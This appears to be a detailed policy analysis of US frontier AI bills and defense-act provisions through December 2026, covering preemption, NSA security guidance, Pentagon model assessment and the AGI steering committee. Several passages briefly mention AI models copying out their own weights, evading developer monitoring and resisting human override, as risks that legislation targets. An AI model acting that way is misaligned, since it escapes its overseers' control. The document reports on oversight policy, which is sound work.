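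The second attempt at preemption was in the FY2026 defense act, but negotiators dropped the provision in December 2025. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* described ARI and similar groups fighting Leading the Future, a political group backed by large Silicon Valley investors that wanted to block state laws in favor of a federal framework. Some Republicans had sought a compromise that would let states keep laws protecting children or preventing fraud. Days after negotiators dropped preemption, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, but an order cannot displace a state law by itself.

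By mid-2026 the states had gone further. Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill only weeks before the June draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. Those modest laws were a natural model for federal rules, and a company that already complied with them would lose little by accepting a federal version.

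Obernolte and Trahan proposed that the states give up some of their power in exchange for Congress regulating the same risks itself. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would displace state laws on model development for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, complained that the draft would put a federal ceiling on protection, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

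The July bill would preempt less state law, but permanently. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how a company handles those risks, or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as the targets. States would keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting minors, and control over what their own governments buy. The exception for minors removes one of the strongest objections to the 2025 proposals.

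The word "new" could mean that the Act voids only state obligations created after enactment, which would leave SB 53 standing, though the sponsors' summary shows that they intend to override it. The ban on state incident reporting rules covers incidents with any "AI model", not just frontier models. A state therefore could not require a developer just under the threshold of 10^26 operations to report a stolen model, and federal law would not require it either.

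### Critics and supporters

Many safety groups liked the bill better than the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but said it still had flaws and that passing it looked like "a pretty heavy lift". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft, thought it "meaningfully better". Trahan's office collected these reactions, so they lean toward praise, but several include specific complaints.

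The most concrete proposal came from the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies how to audit AI companies and wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. As the bill is written, preemption would begin on the day of enactment. The first published frameworks could arrive as much as a year later, and the IVO requirement would start a year after the first license, which could easily be two years or more from enactment. In the meantime, a company could stop following California's law without yet having to follow a federal one. Delaying the start of preemption would easily fix this.

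ARI also objected to preemption and to the loss of the June draft's whistleblower protections. The bill would let members of the public, including employees, report critical safety incidents confidentially to the under secretary, so the claim in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no avenue to report violations is slightly too strong. But the bill would not stop employers from firing employees for making such reports, and the channel does not cover other violations, such as a company ignoring its framework. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, said of such employees that "they just can't keep their job afterward". California's protections for AI whistleblowers would probably survive, because they concern employment, which is not one of the three preempted subjects, but workers in most other states have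 nothing similar.

The same commentary called it a bold bet to displace state laws while the federal version "might not survive review". If a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption in place, neither set of rules would apply to frontier developers.

The sponsors responded mainly by revising the bill. Trahan's office said the July text reflected seven weeks of feedback, which had narrowed preemption and sharpened the rules on auditing and reporting. The section-by-section summary justifies the remaining preemption as limited to the subjects the bill regulates. That principle is fair but fits the incident-reporting clause badly. Some federal rules are also stricter than the state ones. For example, H.R. 9925 requires developers to report an incident within three days, compared with 15 under SB 53.

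Industry mostly wants a single set of rules, and the sponsors appealed to that interest. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a national, risk-based framework. Franklin stressed that it was aimed at only a handful of companies, which addresses the common worry that regulation will crush start-ups. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, praised it for leaving the rest of the industry alone. The few companies in the top tier have more to dislike, because they would have to open their internal systems to an outside body, and an order could shut down a model for up to 45 days before they could challenge it in court on ordinary grounds.

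### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) appears to be stalled in committee. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan listed no later action as of early September. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Its subheading mentions a measure with transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements, which matches the FRONTIER Act, but this doesn't establish that a committee approved the act. Subramanyam was still asking for a markup in late August, and there is no sign of one since. Ten of the 11 could be the bills that the Science Committee approved on June 25.

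The act's sponsors continued their push on September 16, when Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders for immediate action on AI (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The same day, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that members were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick path to a law.

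On November 19, after the election, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues grouped this version with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act in December. It comes closer than the July bill did to requiring approval before models are released. H.R. 9925 will lapse when this Congress ends. A new version would go to an Energy and Commerce Committee with a Democratic majority. Trahan would no longer need a Republican lead sponsor to get it a hearing, but she would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

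## How did the AI security readiness bill become law inside the defense act?

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act is one of the few frontier AI bills whose substance Congress has enacted. House members introduced it in June 2025, and on December 18 a much shorter version became law as section 6601 of the FY2026 defense act. The section orders the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. No company has to follow the guidance, so the bill was much easier to pass than S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act would be. The enacted version dropped the bill's deadlines, its reports to Congress, and its most ambitious idea, a study of how the government might build the most dangerous AI systems itself.

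### What a thief would gain

A company may train a model for months on thousands of chips, but the result is a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief could run a copy without the company's knowledge and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company could not watch for misuse, block the thief's account or withdraw the model. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argued that the theft of unreleased models is a bigger danger than anything involving public ones like ChatGPT.

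Training methods are worth stealing too. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, found that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of American methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computation. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because a company can lock its weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories.

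A separate study on protecting weights, which RAND summarized in a newsletter, identified dozens of methods of attack, from simple confidence tricks to a military takeover. In general terms, attackers can go through:

- Insiders. A spy service can recruit, pressure or plant someone who already has access.
- Suppliers. An attacker can tamper with what the developer buys from others.
- Data centers. An attacker can break into the network, or use a side-channel attack, which works out secrets from physical signs such as a machine's power use or timing.
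- The public interface. An attacker can use model extraction, also called distillation, to copy a model's abilities through its answers.

Some attackers want to do damage rather than steal. In ARI's announcement *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*, MacKenzie cited research by the company Gladstone AI that found relatively cheap attacks could disable top American AI labs for months.

Distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, is the best documented of these methods. A joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and the FBI in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, probably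 with the Chinese government's knowledge.

### Why two camps wanted the same bill

Members who worry about China want to keep the American lead in AI, and a theft could erase it at little cost to the thief. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the Senate version, made this case in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, an announcement from Senator Mark Kelly's office. He said adversaries were racing to "steal and exploit cutting-edge AI systems".

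People who worry about AI safety have their own reasons to want better security. A stolen model would lose its developer's safeguards, and a foreign developer close behind gives American companies a reason to rush. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, combined the two arguments in October 2026 when he and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation. In CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), he said each month of keeping China from stealing American progress was "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". Security also helps prevent loss of control, because many of the barriers that stop a spy from copying a model's weights would also stop the model from copying itself out.

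The safety argument depends on companies using the extra time for safety work, which no version of the bill required. But people could support better security without settling whether companies would use the time that way.

### From a House bill to the defense act

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced H.R. 3919 on June 11, 2025. His cosponsors included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The House referred the bill only to its Intelligence Committee. The bill gave a task to an intelligence agency and none to companies, so no other committee had a strong claim to it.

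The committee then took up the idea in its yearly bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Chairman Rick Crawford had introduced the bill, H.R. 5167, on September 8, and the committee reported it to the House on November 28. Section 411 is titled "AI security playbook", H.R. 3919's name for the document the NSA would write.

Senators Young and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had introduced their version, S. 3202, on November 19. Both sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The two intelligence committees then negotiated one text, which became Division F of the defense act. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* comments on several other sections but does not explain what happened to the playbook.

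S. 3202 was introduced 29 days before the defense act became law, too late to get a vote of its own. Like S. 3202, the act replaced "playbook" with "guidance", covered sabotage as well as theft, and included the AI supply chain. Either the negotiators borrowed from S. 3202, or its sponsors wrote it with the negotiations in mind. Neither H.R. 3919 nor S. 3202 became law under its own number.

### What changed between the texts

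The table compares H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), with S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), and with the enacted text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

| | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies covered | Advanced AI whose theft would be a "grave national security threat" | Same | AI technologies, with no definition |
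| Threats | Theft by states and other well-resourced actors | Theft or sabotage by the same actors | Theft or sabotage by hostile states |
| What the NSA must publish | Unclassified guidelines and a public report | Unclassified best practices, a public report and classified briefing material | Guidance, which may be classified |
| Deadlines | Reports to Congress after 90 and 270 days | Reports to Congress after 180 and 365 days | None |
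| Work with developers | Required, including interviews and site visits | Required, with CAISI and other agencies consulted as appropriate | Optional |
| Study of a secure government project | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on new regulation | Yes, for one clause | None | None |

The boldest part of the House bill, H.R. 3919, was a study of a government AI project. The NSA would have identified the levels of security, if any, that would need "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. It would also have described a hypothetical project to build such systems in a secure government facility, with security clearances and protection against spies. Three months later, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill raised a similar possibility, "potential nationalization". H.R. 3919 required only an analysis, and it specified that the clause on government involvement did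 not authorize any regulation. The Senate bill left out the study and the limit on regulation, which was no longer needed. AI companies and Republicans who wanted less government had obvious reasons to dislike the idea, but no sponsor has explained the omission.

The lack of deadlines may matter more in practice. Section 6601 sets no date and requires no report to Congress, so the intelligence committees will learn how the work is going only if they ask. If Congress had enacted the House bill's schedule on the same day, the final report would have been due by September 14, 2026. Under the Senate's schedule, it would have been due on December 18, 2026.

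The law also dropped the bills' list of dangerous abilities, which described the kind of AI the NSA should consider. Both bills listed weapons and hacking, but also "model autonomy", persuasion and self-improvement, which come from AI safety research. S. 3202 also listed protections for model weights, vetting of employees, network access controls and counterintelligence. Section 6601 mentions none of these, not even model weights, though the NSA could hardly write useful guidance without addressing them.

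Section 6601 kept the core of the proposal. The NSA must identify weak points in advanced AI, work out which parts of its development or supply chain would help an adversary most, and identify ways to defend against attacks and recover from them. The section also lets the NSA provide computing resources to outside partners for work on "model safety and security", a provision that was in neither bill.

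Section 6601 narrows the list of attackers to "nation-state adversaries", which leaves out criminal groups and perhaps some companies. H.R. 3919 counted the "exploitation of public interfaces" as theft, which would cover distillation. It is less clear whether Section 6601 covers distillation by a Chinese company acting with its government's awareness.

### Has the NSA published the guidance?

Apparently not, as of early December 2026. The NSA has put out several documents on AI security since the law passed, but it has not presented any of them as the guidance that section 6601 requires:

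- In March, it issued guidance on risks in the AI supply chain, including poisoned training data and the extraction of data from models, according to the CADE project's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.
- In September, it joined the advisory on Chinese distillation, which recommends countermeasures. This comes closest to what Congress asked for, but it covers only one method of attack.
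- On October 20, the NSA (2026) and other agencies released ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents do harmful things their users did not intend. They "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt them. The subject is loss of control, not foreign spies.

The law allows the NSA to publish the guidance at a classified level and choose who receives it, so companies could already have a version that outsiders have no way of knowing about.

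The NSA had recognized the problem before Congress acted. When the agency announced its AI Security Center in 2023, SecurityWeek reported that an NSA study had identified protecting models from theft and sabotage as a major challenge. The NSA also released advice on securing AI training data in May 2025, a few weeks before H.R. 3919 was introduced. Section 6601 gave the center a legal duty to do work it was already inclined to do. The center has since been renamed, and NSA's page *Super Intelligence Security Center* still describes its mission as secure AI in national security systems and the defense industry. The law adds private companies in general as possible recipients of guidance.

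### What the FY2027 intelligence bills would change

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its next yearly bill, S. 4615, by 14 to 3 in May 2026, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The bill would make changes related to the guidance but would not repeal it, set a deadline for it or make it binding.

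Section 704 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the NSA's center run a subsidized test-bed for outside researchers, who could test companies' models before release if the companies agreed. The NSA would share what it learned so that companies could choose to fix weaknesses. This would be another voluntary testing program, alongside CAISI's and the White House's.

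Section 704 has two drafting problems. It would insert the test-bed where section 6601 put the guidance, leaving two paragraphs numbered 4 and making the guidance's cross-references point to the test-bed. It would also require the NSA to use computing resources provided under President Biden's revoked AI order. The drafters probably reused older text. Negotiators could easily fix both problems.

Section 701 would start a three-year pilot program to share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies, including signs that someone is copying a model or sabotaging its supply chain. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the recipients as frontier developers, but the bill includes only those that provide AI models or infrastructure to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. A company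 without such business could be just as attractive a target but would get nothing. The program also may not set "standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI development, a stricter limit than anything in section 6601.

In the same report, the committee said it had repeatedly heard of a gap in how the government engages AI companies about foreign spying. It directed counterintelligence officials and the FBI to set up briefings for the companies. Sections 810 and 811 would widen the laws against economic espionage and trade secret theft, and would treat any enterprise based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as an arm of a foreign government under those laws. Prosecutors could use these changes against insiders in the United States, but the changes would do little about hackers working from China.

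Most of the other AI sections concern the intelligence agencies' own use of AI. They would require a review of AI's role in choosing targets for lethal strikes, rules for AI agents that handle intelligence, and research on whether AI could cause an unintended escalation. Section 709, which covers chips and other exports, would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses the export of AI technology.

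The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July. Vance (2026) reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* that it would write the NSA's center into law and expand it. There is no sign that either bill has become law, and both would probably need to be included in a defense act that was still unfinished in the fall.

### Guidance that no company has to follow

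The main criticism is that a company can ignore the guidance. Good security is expensive, slows research, limits who can see the code and makes hiring harder. The company bears all of these burdens, but if a foreign army gets the weights, much of the harm falls on other people. Companies will therefore tend to protect their models less than the country would like, and advice from the NSA does not change that incentive. Romney's 2024 bill would have addressed this by requiring developers to meet federal cybersecurity standards.

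The evidence that companies are not yet secure enough is fairly strong, though much of it comes from people who want action. ARI, which endorsed H.R. 3919, cited independent experts who thought the country was years from being able to protect model weights against a well-funded state. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026, seven months after section 6601 became law, that US agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology.

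Supporters can reply that ignorance is part of the problem, since a company that has never seen an attack by a foreign intelligence service may not know what to defend against, while the NSA knows from its own spying how such services work. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their best product. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the bill "the first step toward hardening lab security", which implies that others should follow. Other laws could also give the guidance force. The Pentagon could draw on it for its contracts, which other sections of the same defense act cover, and auditors under a law like the FRONTIER Act could measure a company's security plan against it. I find the point about ignorance convincing, but other laws can give the guidance force only if the NSA publishes something that auditors can use.

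Recent events suggest that the government can influence companies without a binding law, up to a point. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which he likened to "a secret regulatory regime". Section 6601 does not authorize any of these actions.

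House Democrats, who take the majority in January, want new security rules for AI companies, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Republicans answered that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

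## What have the defense acts required on advanced AI itself?

The FY2026 defense act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which aim to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI. One of them, section 6601, requires the NSA to write guidance against theft. Four of the provisions deal with how the Defense Department secures, tests and oversees AI. All four put duties on the department, and only section 1513 extends to companies, through their contracts, so a developer that sells only to the public has no duties under any of the four.

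| Section | What the department must do | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1513 | Write security requirements for AI suppliers | Status update to Congress by June 16, 2026 |
| 1533 | Set one method for assessing AI models | Team formed by June 1, 2026; method finished by June 1, 2027; major systems assessed by January 1, 2028 |
| 1534 | Promote isolated test environments | Task force formed by April 1, 2026; briefing to Congress by August 1, 2026 |
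| 1535 | Form the AI Futures Steering Committee | Committee formed by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 |

According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1532 of the act also bars the department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, the investment firm behind it, High Flyer, or China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The secretary can grant waivers for research and some security missions. The ban depends on where a system comes from, so it doesn't cover dangerous American models.

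### Security requirements for suppliers

Section 1513 requires the department to work with industry and academia on a security framework for AI systems, covering threats such as insiders, poisoned training data and tampering by adversaries. The department must then add the resulting practices to its purchasing rules or "take other similar action". Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department would have to follow the practices. Section 1512 is the counterpart for the department's own systems.

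This is a stronger tool than the NSA's guidance, because a supplier that ignores a contract term can lose the contract. Its strength depends on the terms the department writes, and Congress told it to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already favored speed by the time work was due to start. In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "speed wins" and accepted "the risks of imperfect alignment" as smaller than the risks of moving too slowly. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed on contractor security too unless Congress pushes back.

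### One method for assessing models

Section 1533 creates a team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), the official who runs the Pentagon's AI programs. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the models the department already uses, covering performance, testing, documentation, security and the department's ethical principles. It must also write guidelines for models the department might buy. Officials will examine models more closely when they are used for riskier jobs, so a tool that recommends targets should get more scrutiny than one that summarizes travel policy.

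Congress set no performance standard for models. A fixed standard would have become outdated quickly, but terms such as "governance structures" are so open that members will struggle to tell whether the team has succeeded. The framework is due a year and a half after the act became law, and the first required assessments are due seven months later, by which time developers will have replaced most of the models in use today. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the department 120 days to change its purchasing so it could adopt the newest models quickly. If the department met both deadlines, it would change how it buys models months before it had a method for assessing them.

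The required assessments cover only "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year in the department, and exclude systems used solely for research or testing. A planning tool that 40 officers on a combat staff rely on would not be covered. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful and sensitive systems may have few users, and they want Congress to ask how the department will assess those.

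The sandboxes in section 1534 are isolated computer systems where staff can try AI tools without affecting real operations. Congress wanted them for training as much as for testing, including for people with little technical skill. They should make the department more competent with AI, but the section does not require anyone to show that a system is safe before it leaves the sandbox.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

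Section 1535 addresses the concerns of AI safety researchers most directly. It sets up a committee of senior officials to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. The act uses the term repeatedly but never defines it.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had proposed the committee in a separate bill in July 2025. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and set the same April 1, 2026 deadline. By December, the compromise defense bill used the vaguer name "AI Futures" but still included AGI among the committee's duties, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). Rounds's bill was thus also absorbed into the defense bill, and its substance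 seems to have survived better than that of the AI security readiness bill.

The committee's co-chairs are the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the CDAO. The secretary can add others. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the duties, which are to:

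- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" system, up to and including AGI;
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to new chip designs;
- assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to build AGI, and develop defenses;
- work out what advanced AI would do to military networks, training and command;
- produce a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with measurable goals.

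The last of these covers control. The strategy has to set out ethical, policy and technical guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" and prevent misuse. It also has to assess whether people could override an AI system by technical, policy or other means. But the guardrails apply only "to the extent practical", and a finding that commanders could not reliably override a system would not stop the department from fielding it. Still, the law orders some of the most senior people in the military to study loss of control over AI in their own forces, while Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, which would have the Energy Department study it in commercial models, has not had a committee vote.

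The steering committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex, and publish the unclassified part. Section 6601 has no such requirement, so outsiders will be able to judge the committee's work more easily than the NSA's.

### Does the committee exist?

As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the department had set up the committee by the April deadline or held a meeting, and no announcement has come to light since. The department does not have to announce either step, so the committee could have been meeting for months. If it started on time and met only as often as the act requires, it would meet three or four times before the report is due.

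One senator has taken a public interest in the committee. On March 3, 2026, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for it. His letter, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), suggests six subjects, including how far Chinese developers are behind, whether AI that does AI research could give one country a lasting lead, how China might sabotage American development, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese AI project. The letter does not address human override of the Pentagon's own systems. The committee's mandate covers both China and human control of AI, but China is likely to get more attention if Banks is the committee's main audience in Congress.

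### The FY2027 bills

By the fall, only the House had passed a version of the next defense act. Banks, utilities and other industries were still lobbying to add provisions to it on November 2, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). No final text has been found as of early December, so everything below is a proposal.

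The committee texts include provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, using AI agents at scale, and promoting competition among AI suppliers, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The incident provisions would give the Pentagon, for systems it runs itself, some of the duties that the FRONTIER Act would give developers. They would not require a company to report problems its model caused for a civilian customer.

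An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would add preparation for AGI to the CDAO's permanent duties. This duty would outlast the steering committee, which expires at the end of 2027. The filing is weak evidence that the amendment will be adopted. The larger fight in this year's bill is over chip exports, which several senators also tried to settle through the defense act.

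### The October bill on Pentagon suppliers

The most demanding proposal came too late for either chamber's text. In October 2026, Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that it would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to:

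- disclose their security practices and who has access to their model weights and training;
- report national-security incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is material;
- certify at least every 90 days that what they have told the department is still accurate.

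They would have to disclose, among other things, past evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions." A model's attempt to get around its developer's monitoring would therefore be a matter for the Pentagon even if no spy was involved.

Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill alone in June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) also covered theft of model weights, including a model's attempts to copy out its own. It would have required a senior official to approve any "high-consequence" use of AI, such as targeting or nuclear command, before the military deployed it, and to confirm that operators could override or shut down the system. Vincent mentions no such approval rule in describing the October bill, which had a Republican cosponsor, a title about insider threats, and a narrower purpose.

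The two sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the same disclosure rules, much as the two camps had with the AI security readiness bill. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails" and that the results could be catastrophic for national security. Banks talked about adversaries stealing American technology and the need to stop insider threats.

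The $100 million threshold would probably cover the largest suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier companies, and in May 2026 it agreed with eight firms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks. Anthropic was not among the eight. It had been in a dispute with the department since early in the year over limits on military use of its Claude models, and the dispute was still unresolved in October. A law that depends on contracts might therefore miss one of the leading developers. No action on the bill since its introduction has come to light.

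### An antitrust exemption for AI companies

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Two AI companies that warned each other about a Chinese distillation campaign would run little risk, but if they agreed to hold back a new model because it seemed dangerous, a court might treat that as an ordinary agreement to limit output. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argued that uncertainty about which agreements are legal can deter even legitimate cooperation on security, and supported a bill to remove that uncertainty.

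On July 23, 2026, Banks and Schiff introduced that bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share threat information and coordinate defenses in good faith, while leaving price-fixing, boycotts and the division of markets illegal. The announcement from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage. The bill also covers risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and "loss of operational control over advanced AI systems". Its endorsers include Google, the Heritage Foundation, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a range of support that few frontier AI proposals have had.

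A version for the House defense bill was already circulating. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered in June, would protect exchanging information and help on AI security risks. It would also protect coordinating strategies to reduce those risks, including by delay. The senators' announcement does not mention delay. This difference is large because coordinated delay is what antitrust enforcers would most want to stop if the motive were profit.

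According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had secured a narrow AI antitrust exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, but it appears to have dropped out during negotiations. The separate bill, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026), and there is no sign that the committee has acted on it.

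By the fall, the companies were asking for much more. They had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging," the administration meant that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. From the left, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request a ruse. Not all of that criticism applies to the narrow bill, which protects only good-faith work on listed risks. But the public argument is now about the broad version, which probably makes the narrow one harder to add quietly to a defense act. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation.

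Of the defense-act proposals described here, only the exemption would have affected developers whether or not they sold to the Pentagon. It would have given them permission without requiring them to share anything.

### Expertise and precedent, or studies without force?

Supporters of the defense-act approach can point to the Pentagon's size as a customer. A company may sell the same model to the Pentagon and the public, and keep its weights on one set of servers. If section 1513 leads to a contract term requiring better protection for those servers, the public version benefits too. Any later regulator could also borrow methods from officials who have spent two years testing models, and perhaps hire some of them.

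The Pentagon's buying power can also weaken safeguards. Its January strategy says that responsible AI should use models without company policies that limit lawful military uses, according to the Government Accountability Office (2026). A developer that wants a Pentagon contract may have to remove restrictions it thinks are prudent.

The department has run its existing AI oversight poorly. Auditors found that its office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and has no charter, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog summary of the auditors' report. That council had existed since 2021, so the new steering committee, which has no staff or budget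 of its own, could easily lapse too. Busy co-chairs might send subordinates, who would write a report that avoids the hard disagreements.

Requiring a report is also a weak tool because the Pentagon owes Congress so many. The number rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, whose office has a seat on the steering committee, said AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

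Section 1535 of the FY2026 act doesn't restrict funding or travel if the required report is late, so the department would face only a letter of complaint. Section 1509 of the same act is stricter, limiting money for a command-and-control program until the secretary delivers a framework for it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate's FY2027 bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

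Congress's record on autonomous weapons is the best evidence for the precedent argument. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with waivers for urgent military need. The FY2024 defense act required the department to brief Congress whenever it changed the directive. The FY2025 act added yearly reports on the weapons approved, and section 1061 of the FY2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver. For FY2027, both chambers have proposed requirements for the policy itself, beyond reporting. The House text would make the department update its policy within a year and set procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force, and the Senate text would write a detailed policy into law.

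Those early briefing requirements did little by themselves, but they kept the committees informed and gave them something to build on each year. It took about two and a half years to go from a briefing requirement to proposed rules. The steering committee on AGI expires two years after Congress created it.

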